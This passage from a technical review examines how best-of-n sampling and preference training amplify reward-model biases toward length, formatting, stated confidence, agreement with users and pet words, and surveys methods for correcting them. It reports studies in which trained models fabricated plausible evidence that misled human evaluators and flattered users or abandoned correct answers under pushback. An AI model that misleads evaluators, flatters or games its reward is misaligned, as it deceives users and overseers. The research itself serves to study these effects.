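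*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the better output with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so the policy's KL divergence from the original model can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

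The formula fails there because the same output appears repeatedly among the samples. If no answer has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. A base policy will hardly ever write the same 200-word sleep advice twice, so the formula is nearly exact for chat answers of that kind. It can be badly wrong for one-word replies.

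Beirami and colleagues also show that, when the reward model scores both, the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the base policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 94% for n = 16 and 98% for n = 64, so a few dozen samples are enough to get most of the possible wins by this measure.

### Length moves by about one standard deviation

Suppose that, among the answers to a prompt, length and reward both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. An answer whose reward is one standard deviation above average is then, on average, ρ standard deviations longer than average. The selected answer has the highest of n rewards, so

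average shift in length = ρ · mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 8 it is 1.42. Singhal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, so best-of-8 with that reward model should lengthen answers by about one standard deviation.

Their longest-of-eight baseline lets us express this in tokens. Picking the longest answer is equivalent to a correlation of 1 with length, and it added 41 tokens to an average of 100. The bell-curve model therefore predicts that a correlation of 0.72 would add about 30, for an average of 130 tokens, compared with the 230 that PPO produced.

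The shift grows slowly with the number of samples. Doubling the shift at n = 8 takes more than 250 samples, whereas in the bell-curve model of training, halving β doubles the shift. The strength of the correlation between reward and length matters more. At the average correlation of 0.10 that Fein and colleagues found for newer reward models, even best-of-64 would shift length by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, toward longer or shorter answers depending on the reward model.

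### Lists compete with quality

In the running example, the base policy writes lists 20% of the time, and lists earn 0.20 more reward than plain answers. If quality also varies within each format, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one reward unit, a list outscores a randomly drawn plain answer only 56% of the time. The share of lists among the selected answers then rises to 26% at n = 16 and 28% at n = 64.

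The last column of the table shows the share when quality does not vary. A response with a list then wins whenever the draws include one, so the share is 1 − 0.8^n.

| n | Expected maximum, mₙ | Shift in length at a correlation of 0.72 (standard deviations) | Lists selected, quality varies by 1 | Lists selected, quality equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.02 | 25% | 83% |
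| 16 | 1.77 | 1.27 | 26% | 97% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.69 | 28% | over 99.9% |

When quality varies, best-of-n sampling shifts length much more than list use because length correlates much more strongly with reward. In this example, list use has a correlation of only 0.08 with reward.

When every candidate is equally good, best-of-n can amplify a trait more than training does. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy writes lists 65% of the time, whether or not quality varies. Best-of-16 reaches 97% if quality is equal, and would even if the gap were only 0.02, because it picks the highest-scoring candidate however small the lead. Prompts with easy answers may come close to this equal-quality case. If sixteen versions of the sleep advice all give the same three tips, the reward model can rank them on little except style.

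When answers to a prompt differ in quality, the reward model's small bonus for lists rarely affects which answer is selected. Best-of-n selects only the highest-scoring answer, so a plain answer that is better by one reward unit beats a list with a bonus of 0.20. In the training formula, however, such differences in quality cancel out.

### Why training can go further

Best-of-n sampling and training differ much less when they move the policy equally far. In the example with varying quality, the optimal policy for training at β = 0.4 is about 3.1 nats from the base policy, almost the same distance as best-of-64. That policy writes lists 29% of the time, compared with 28% for best-of-64.

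At β = 0.1, however, the optimal policy is about 50 nats from the reference policy, and best-of-n would need more than 10²² samples to reach that distance. Real rewards don't follow a bell curve that far into the tail, and PPO can stop well short of its optimum, so the number only illustrates how much more pressure an ordinary-looking β can exert. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than KL-penalized reinforcement learning, so its mild effect on style doesn't mean that it optimizes poorly.

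Selection also cannot return an answer that the base policy did not write. Since U is at most 1, no answer or trait can become more than n times as common. In one training run by Zhang and colleagues, PPO raised the share of answers with bold text from 0.37% to 22.7%. Best-of-16 on the same starting model could have raised it to at most 5.9%.

PPO is not bound by this limit because it keeps sampling new answers from the policy it is training, while best-of-n always samples from the same base policy. Once the PPO policy produces somewhat longer answers, the next batch contains some that are longer still, and the reward model can give higher scores to those.

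Selection also compounds if a developer fine-tunes the model on the selected answers and then selects again. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta used best-of-n answers to fine-tune Llama 2. If fine-tuning perfectly reproduced the distribution of selected answers, two rounds of best-of-16 would equal one round of best-of-256, because the sample sizes multiply. Five rounds would equal best-of-n with about a million samples, and lists would make up about 40% of the selected answers in the example with varying quality. Real fine-tuning is imperfect, so the share could be higher or lower.

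### A test of the direction

According to the quantile rule, best-of-n should make a trait more common where the reward favours it and less common where the reward disfavours it. Shapira and colleagues tested this on agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Such agreement is a matter of content, not style, but the same rule applies.

They first sorted the prompts by whether the 64 agreeing or the 64 correcting answers had scored higher on average. The agreeing answers had scored higher on 30–40% of the prompts. They then drew new answers from a separate instruction-tuned model, without telling it to agree or to correct, and applied best-of-n with the same reward model. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others.

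Part of this result was inevitable because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the result could still have failed to appear, because the sorting used answers written to instructions, which might have differed too much from what a model writes without them. The sorting also used average rewards, while best-of-n depends on the highest ones.

The second problem may be rare at practical sample sizes. In the earlier example, lists had a higher average reward but a slightly narrower spread (0.95 instead of 1), and strong training reversed the direction of the change. Best-of-n would need tens of thousands of samples to reverse it. A few exceptional answers in one group could cause a reversal with far fewer samples, so the average reward is a good guide to the direction only when the two groups have similar distributions.

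The reward model may also have favoured the agreeing answers for their tone, the confound mentioned earlier, or for their length, which Shapira and colleagues did not control for. These possibilities matter for a study of sycophancy but matter less for the quantile rule, which predicts the same change whichever feature raised the reward.

After PPO training, the instruction-tuned model agreed with users more often across the full set of prompts. This result is harder to interpret, because the reward favoured correction on most prompts and that alone would not predict an overall increase in agreement. The overall change also depends on how large the reward gap is on each prompt and how often the model agreed there before training.

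### Bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues tried best-of-n sampling with the reward models they had trained on format-biased labels. The base policy was an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, and the prompts were 805 from AlpacaEval and about 2,000 from UltraFeedback. They counted how many of the selected answers contained bold text or a list.

With the reward model biased toward both formats, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are small compared with the reward model's strong bias in the format-only pairs, where it scored the bold version higher 83% of the time and the list version higher 80% of the time.

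One likely reason is that formatting competes with quality. Those percentages measure how often the formatted version won but not by how much, so the bonus for formatting may be small compared with the other differences among a model's answers. The base policy may also format all of its answers to some prompts and none to others, and selection, like training, cannot change the share of formatted answers on those prompts.

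The shares also rose with the baseline reward model, although it had shown no clear preference for lists in the format-only pairs. A preference for list formatting therefore cannot easily explain why best-of-n selected more lists. Perhaps the answers with lists tended to be fuller or better organized, and the reward model scored them higher for that reason. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that best-of-n amplifies a trait that correlates with quality among the candidates, even when raters are indifferent to the trait itself.

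## Confidence, formatting and pet words in trained models

Training can change formatting much more than best-of-n selection does. Zhang and colleagues trained three policies against the reward model that favoured bold text and lists. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B that formatted its answers far less than the model in their best-of-n test, which makes an increase easier to see.

For offline DPO, the starting model generated five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and DPO trained on the answers the reward model ranked best and worst for each prompt. Iterative DPO and PPO are online methods, meaning that they learn from answers the policy generates during training. For iterative DPO, Zhang and colleagues split the same prompts into three batches and had the latest policy generate new answers to each batch. PPO samples new answers throughout training.

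| Policy | Bold text | Lists | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

PPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 80 but the odds of a list by only 2.4. In pairs that differed only in format, the reward model gave higher scores to bold text and to lists about equally often, but the bonus for bold text may have been larger. Bold text may also suit many prompts that lists don't.

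Zhang and colleagues deliberately biased this reward model, so the figures do not show the effect of ordinary labels. But they also list two models that other groups trained from the same starting point, using larger preference datasets with no planted format pairs. One, trained with iterative DPO, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The other, trained with PPO, used bold text in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. Ordinary preference data can apparently increase formatting about as much as a planted bias can.

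The trained policies won more comparisons on AlpacaEval but were hardly better at tasks with checkable answers. On a harder mathematics test and a programming test, all three stayed within 1.5 points of the starting model. Some of the higher win rate may come from formatting, because the correction adjusts only for length and the judge, GPT-4, favours bold text and lists. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 chose answer B over answer A on a question about a building's shadow, but chose A once A had bold text. The policies may also have become more helpful in ways that mathematics and programming tests don't measure.

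### Why online training adds more formatting

Offline DPO had few examples of bold text to learn from, because only one answer in 270 contained it before training. Even if those answers were spread evenly over the prompts, fewer than 2% of prompts (about 1,100 of the 60,000) would have one in their set of five. Lists appeared in most sets of five, which may be why offline DPO raised their share much closer to the online results.

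Online training produces more formatted answers to learn from. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO used about as much formatting as offline DPO did after all 60,000, so the extra prompts answered by the old model had added little. But once 4% of the model's answers contain bold text, sampling five new answers per prompt yields at least one with bold text on up to a fifth of prompts, ten times as many as at the start. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute the stronger bias to continued exploration, which lets the policy find and exploit what the reward model favours.

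Iterative DPO also loosens the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues updated the reference model after each round, so the penalty measured distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. If every round reached its optimum, three rounds at β = 0.1 would be equivalent to one round at β = 0.033. With a reward gap of 0.20, the odds of a trait would grow by a factor of about 400 after three rounds, compared with 7.4 after one round at β = 0.1.

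The comparison with PPO is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues set β at 0.1 for DPO but started PPO at 0.01. PPO's lead over offline DPO could therefore come from the weaker penalty as well as from new samples. Even with the weaker penalty, PPO added less formatting than iterative DPO, which is further evidence that PPO can stop well short of its optimum.

### Higher stated confidence

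Confidence is harder to count than bold text, but there is some evidence that ordinary preference labels favour it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a regression to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, and an authoritative answer was also more likely to be chosen when the other features were held equal.

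*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied a more measurable form of confidence, in which a model answers a question and then rates its certainty from 0 to 10. The researchers first tested reward models on identical answers, adding a high rating (7 to 10) to one copy and a low rating (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the high rating, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low rating and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without ratings.

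Raters probably did not teach this preference directly. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no prompts asking for confidence ratings. The reward models may have learned to favour confident wording and then extended this to numerical ratings. That would fit the earlier finding that reward models give hedged answers lower scores, but Leng and colleagues did not trace the preference to particular labels.

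Trained policies give higher confidence ratings. Leng and colleagues compared two public models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, with their versions from before preference training. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, the earlier versions gave a range of ratings, while the trained versions gave mostly high ones.

A higher confidence rating is a fault only if accuracy does not rise with it. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. It groups answers by stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages these differences. If a model always claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, the error is 20 percentage points.

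Leng and colleagues ran PPO on Llama3-8B in two ways, using the same reward model. One run used ordinary prompts, while the other added a request for a confidence rating to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table gives results for CommonsenseQA and for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The confidence columns show the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

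| Policy | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Implied confidence | TruthfulQA: accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 20.8 | 93% | 41.1% | 46.1 | 87% |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 17.3 | 94% | 46.5% | 42.5 | 89% |
| PPO, some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 | almost 100% | 44.1% | 54.8 | 99% |

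With ordinary prompts, confidence rose slightly but accuracy rose more, so calibration improved. Across six datasets and two prompting methods, this run lowered Llama's calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons. Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO worsens calibration. That claim fits their other model, Mistral-7B, somewhat better. When Mistral answered directly, its calibration error rose on five of the six datasets, though by less than two points each time.

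The run with prompts for confidence ratings had the opposite result for Llama, raising the calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons. Llama's ratings were now close to certainty almost every time, so they carried little information. On CommonsenseQA, the chance that a correct answer had a higher rating than an incorrect one, with ties counting half, fell from 59% to 51%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

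One would expect this difference if PPO can reinforce only what the policy writes during training. On ordinary prompts the policy probably wrote few ratings, so PPO had few high ratings to reinforce, even though the reward model preferred them. Once the prompts asked for ratings, PPO pushed them nearly to the maximum.

Models also sometimes give up correct answers after stating high confidence in them. Sharma and colleagues found this when they asked five chat models factual questions and replied to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If raters favour both an authoritative tone and agreement with the user, training could encourage a model to sound certain, then back down when a user objects.

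### Answers that evaluators wrongly accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could write their own tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, who earned more for correct judgements.

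They trained small models with PPO. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on human judgements of arguments about such stories. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
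| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were correct, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. Evaluators also put in at least as much effort with the trained models, using the full three minutes for both reading models and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

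Training changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Both reading models invented evidence, but the untrained model's was sometimes nonsensical, while the trained model produced plausible statistics and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this result applies to ordinary training. They examine the code and rerun the reading experiment with the Arena reward model. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the policy. Chandna and colleagues estimate, using GPT-4o as the judge, that 86–88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward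 models received none of the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check its answers against the text.

When both models could see the full story, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. But Chandna and colleagues had also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. When they kept those two changes and shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story explains most of the gain, but the other changes also mattered.

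Wen and colleagues told the critics that they deliberately withheld information from the reward model because real evaluators cannot check a long text in a few minutes. That is a reasonable model of hurried raters, who missed most factual errors in Hosking and colleagues' study. But it does not justify shortening the story given to the policy, since a developer would normally want the policy to have the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues found that roughly a third of the prompts in the programming task were also cut off, but they did not rerun that task or repeat the human evaluations.

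The results therefore show that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward does not distinguish them from correct ones. They do not reliably indicate how large this effect would be in a well-built system. In support of this reading, Wen and colleagues found that when they trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

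### A preference for familiar wording

Raters may also favour text simply because it sounds familiar, which the 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* calls typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), that paper found that raters tend to prefer answers that a base model gives a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that estimates the raters' preferences perfectly would keep this bias.

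The effect on the policy follows from the formula for the optimum. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's quality, q(y), and a familiarity bonus, α · ln π₀(y). Then

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

The bonus raises the base policy's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

For example, the base policy might open its sleep advice in one of three equally good ways, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Suppose that when one opening is twice as probable as another, raters choose it 52% of the time, two points above chance. This makes α about 0.12. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses the three openings 80%, 18% and 2% of the time. At β = 0.05, the first opening reaches 91% and the last almost disappears.

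The formula is less realistic for whole answers. Each extra token lowers an answer's probability, so a bonus for total probability would favour short answers and work against the usual preference for longer ones. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of length, a researcher would have to measure familiarity per token or compare answers of equal length.

Chat models have lost variety, but preference labels are only one possible cause. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts where every option should be equally likely. The paper links this to the training that turns a base model into an instruction-following one, which includes more than preference optimization. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on example answers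 can leave a model with too much or too little variety, depending on the model and the dataset.

Some of the variety can be recovered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, which involves prompting a model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and then drawing one from the list. The model's weights stay the same, so any variety this restores must have survived training.

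Typicality bias can explain why a model's answers are so alike better than it can explain pet words such as "delve", which many readers now treat as a sign of chatbot writing. If a base policy seldom uses a word where a more common one would do, a bonus for familiar text makes that word even rarer. The word could spread if the reward favoured it or a trait that goes with it, such as a formal tone, or if the model learned it from example answers. Counting "delve" in published writing cannot separate these causes. Researchers would need to compare the same model before and after preference training, and check how the reward model scores similar answers with and without the word.

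### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT sounded overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so both words may still have been rare.

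The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be enthusiastic about knowledge and playful with language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

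The instructions could explain part of this, since they ask for playful language. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

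OpenAI wanted to reward a playful style, but it also unintentionally rewarded the metaphors about goblins and other creatures that some playful answers contained. As the covariance identity implies, a trait can become more common because it occurs alongside whatever earns the reward.

The habit then spread to samples without the Nerdy instructions, even though OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only with them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups. The formula for the optimal policy does not predict this because it treats every prompt separately. A real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

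Training on the model's own outputs could strengthen the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, and the model then produces it more often. Developers use some of those outputs for fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more likely. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" also turned out to be tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

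OpenAI says a verbal tic can also spread through model outputs reused in preference data. If both answers in a labelled pair mention goblins, the rater's choice between them cannot discourage the word.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's use of creature words fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered them out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them.

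OpenAI built this reward for the Nerdy personality, and its account does not show that the preference for creatures came from rater labels. The case so far supports only the second half of the mechanism, in which optimization turns an unnoticed preference in the reward into a habit. Even that evidence is observational, because OpenAI does not report training the same model without the reward, which would show how much of the increase the reward caused.

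### When users supply the feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Feedback from users, not comparisons by hired raters, had shifted the model's behaviour. Chandna and colleagues consider this difference important. They accept that optimizing for user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiments show how often training on raters' labels does so. The effects could differ because people asking about their own essay or plan may enjoy praise for it, while a rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question has less at stake.

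Raters' labels also somewhat favor answers that agree with the user, but stronger optimization does not always increase agreement. When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy became more common and others less common. They suggest that the preference model also rewarded other features, which could outweigh agreement.

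## What happens when the bias is corrected at each stage

A developer can correct a stylistic bias in the labels, in the reward model or during policy optimization. Each correction also tests the cause of the bias. For example, if answers stop getting longer once the labels no longer favour length, the labels were causing the increase.

### Changing which labels the model sees

Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data by length. They grouped the pairs by how much longer or shorter the preferred answer was, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if pairs whose preferred answer was 20 tokens longer outnumbered pairs whose preferred answer was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded some of the longer ones until the numbers matched. In the balanced data, the longer answer is the preferred one half the time at every length difference.

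They also tried adding random pairs, in which a prompt's losing answer is labeled better than a winning answer to a different prompt. The losing answer is preferred because it is relevant to the prompt. Winning answers tend to be longer, so length is a slightly misleading cue in these pairs.

| Dataset | Labels | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of length and reward | Tokens after PPO | Preferred to standard PPO |
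|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | – |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | training failed | – |
| WebGPT | Random pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack Exchange | Original | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | – |
| Stack Exchange | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack Exchange | Random pairs added | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD | Original | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | – |
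| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | Random pairs added | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

Balancing worked best on Stack Exchange. Answers shrank from the starting model's 203 tokens to 148, and the simulated annotators preferred them to the standard PPO answers by 57% to 43%. These annotators may favour long answers, so their preference for much shorter ones is more convincing. The labels must therefore have caused most of the earlier growth in length.

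On WebGPT, balancing produced a reward model barely more accurate than chance, and PPO could not raise its reward. Always picking the longer answer matches 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, so the original reward model was only about six points more accurate than that rule. A repeat by Bu and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues summarize, went somewhat better. Their reward model lost only 3.2 points of accuracy, but the policy's answers fell to 125 tokens, below the starting model's 198. A GPT-4o judge preferred the balanced policy 25% of the time and the model it was compared with 45% of the time.

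Balancing can overcorrect when longer answers are better. Discarding a share of the pairs that the longer answer won multiplies its odds of winning by the share kept, whatever the quality of the two answers. In the earlier example, raters ignored length, but the longer answer won 55.5% of pairs because it was more often the better one. Balancing keeps 44.5/55.5, or 80%, of those wins, so the longer of two equally good answers wins 44.5% of the time. The reward model therefore learns to lower the longer answer's score by about 0.22 (−ln 0.80), although the raters had no length bias. If the 55.5% had come entirely from a label tilt, balancing would have removed it exactly.

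On RLCD, the correlation barely changed and answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens, probably because length there is a proxy for some other trait of the preferred answers.

Adding random pairs was the only change to the labels that did not reduce accuracy on any dataset. On RLCD it also lowered the correlation to 0.43, but the answers became longer than under standard PPO. The correlation does not reliably predict what a policy will do, because it also falls when rewards vary more for other reasons.

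Newer papers that add artificial pairs report better results, according to Lamparth and colleagues. *RRM* (2025), which also re-pairs answers with other prompts, raised a Gemma model's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% while shortening its answers. But the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Kim and colleagues designed pairs to separate content from verbosity, which raised the win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%. Each result comes from one family of models and has no reported margin of error.

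### Asking for several scores

Raters can also score several criteria separately instead of giving one verdict. Some datasets have separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a developer can give verbosity no weight. But these scores are correlated. If raters give longer answers higher marks for helpfulness, dropping the verbosity score does not remove that preference.

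There is little evidence that separate scores remove a human bias. In Wu and Aji's experiment, separate scores helped language models but did not significantly help crowdworkers.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. When they gave relevance more weight, PPO produced shorter answers, but the factuality and completeness rewards fell. Separate scores showed this trade-off, which a single score would have hidden, but did not prevent it. These rewards came from the same models used in training, so their fall may not match a fall in true quality.

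### Taking length out of the reward

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model by using two output layers, called heads, on one shared language model. Training fits the sum of the two heads' scores to the labels. It also pushes one score to track length and the other to be unrelated to length. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other head's score. If the labels add 0.20 to the reward for each standard deviation of length, the discarded head can account for that 0.20.

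On held-out preference data, the remaining head's correlation with length was close to zero and its accuracy hardly fell. Policies trained against it scored higher than ordinary ones at the same answer length. Two later re-tests were less favourable. Bu and colleagues found no advantage on WebGPT, where GPT-4o preferred the ODIN policy 28% of the time and the uncorrected one 31%. The ODIN answers were shorter, however (206 tokens against 261). Kim and colleagues found that their ODIN policy had a lower length-corrected win rate than the uncorrected policy, but it also did worse than its own starting model, so the re-implementation may have failed.

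Bu and colleagues think that discarding the length head goes too far, because some prompts call for detail. They keep the head and multiply its score by a weight that depends on the prompt. In a single run, GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy 37% of the time and the uncorrected one 28% of the time. The corrected policy's responses were also shorter, at 228 tokens compared with 261.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which leaves the reward model as it is and corrects its scores afterwards. They score many answers, fit a smooth curve f for the average reward at each length, and subtract it:

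corrected reward = r(x, y) − f(length of y)

If 300-token answers have an average reward of 1.2 and 100-token answers have an average of 0.4, subtracting these averages lowers a 300-token answer's reward from 1.5 to 0.3 and a 100-token answer's from 0.9 to 0.5, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. This correction is right only if long and short answers are equally good on average, which the method assumes. Huang and colleagues report that training with DPO on the corrected rewards raised length-corrected win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points.

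The curve can also reflect differences between prompts rather than between answers. Suppose prompts that need longer answers also get higher rewards, by 0.5 for every 100 tokens, but length doesn't affect the reward among answers to the same prompt. The curve still rises with length, so subtracting it lowers the reward of a 110-token answer by about 0.1 relative to a 90-token answer to the same prompt. The correction has created a bias against length, and the policy responds to it because optimization compares only answers to the same prompt.

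Lamparth and colleagues found this problem when they re-tested the method with best-of-64 sampling and five reward models, four of them recent. With all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K. After the correction, the recent reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K. The selected answers changed little overall, with length-corrected win rates between 48.2% and 51.2% against the uncorrected selection, but one reward model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The re-test used one fixed correction strength, so tuning it for each reward model might give better results.

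Fein and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. They find the average difference in the reward model's internal activations between the two and remove that component before the model computes its score. In the same re-test, this weakened the link with length on AlpacaEval for all five reward models and improved the selected answers for four. With the fifth, the win rate fell to 46.2%. Three of the five researchers who ran the re-test had also helped develop this method.

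### A penalty just large enough

Rather than removing a trait from the reward altogether, Shapira and colleagues ask for the smallest change that stops optimization from making it more common. Among all policies that show the trait no more often than the base policy, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. The solution is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every answer with the trait. With β again as the weight on the KL penalty, the amount for each prompt is

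penalty = β · ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's answers with the trait, and m₀ is the same average over the answers without it.

If lists receive 0.20 more reward than otherwise identical plain answers, a penalty of 0.20 keeps their share at the base policy's 20% at any β, while training still shifts probability toward the better lists and the better plain answers. If rewards vary more among lists than among plain answers, the penalty needed to hold that share grows as β shrinks. With normally distributed rewards, an average gap of 0.20, and standard deviations of 1.05 for lists and 1 for plain answers, the penalty is 0.25 at β = 1 and 0.71 at β = 0.1.

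A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds the trait at its base rate on average. They have not tested either version. The closest evidence they cite comes from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and made best-of-n answers less sycophantic.

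The method needs a detector that identifies the trait in answers during training. A program can count words or asterisks reliably, but agreement and confidence are harder to detect. Shapira and colleagues point out that a user's opinion is often only implied, and that an answer can endorse it through selective framing. They suggest using a language model as judge, training a small classifier, or detecting the trait from the model's activations, but warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

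Even a fairly accurate detector can fail under strong optimization. Suppose it misses one list in ten, or 2% of the base policy's answers. Those lists escape the penalty and keep their extra 0.20 reward. At β = 0.1, lists rise from 20% of answers to 29%, compared with 65% without the penalty. At β = 0.05, they rise to 61%, and most of them are ones the detector misses.

### Several reward models with the same bias

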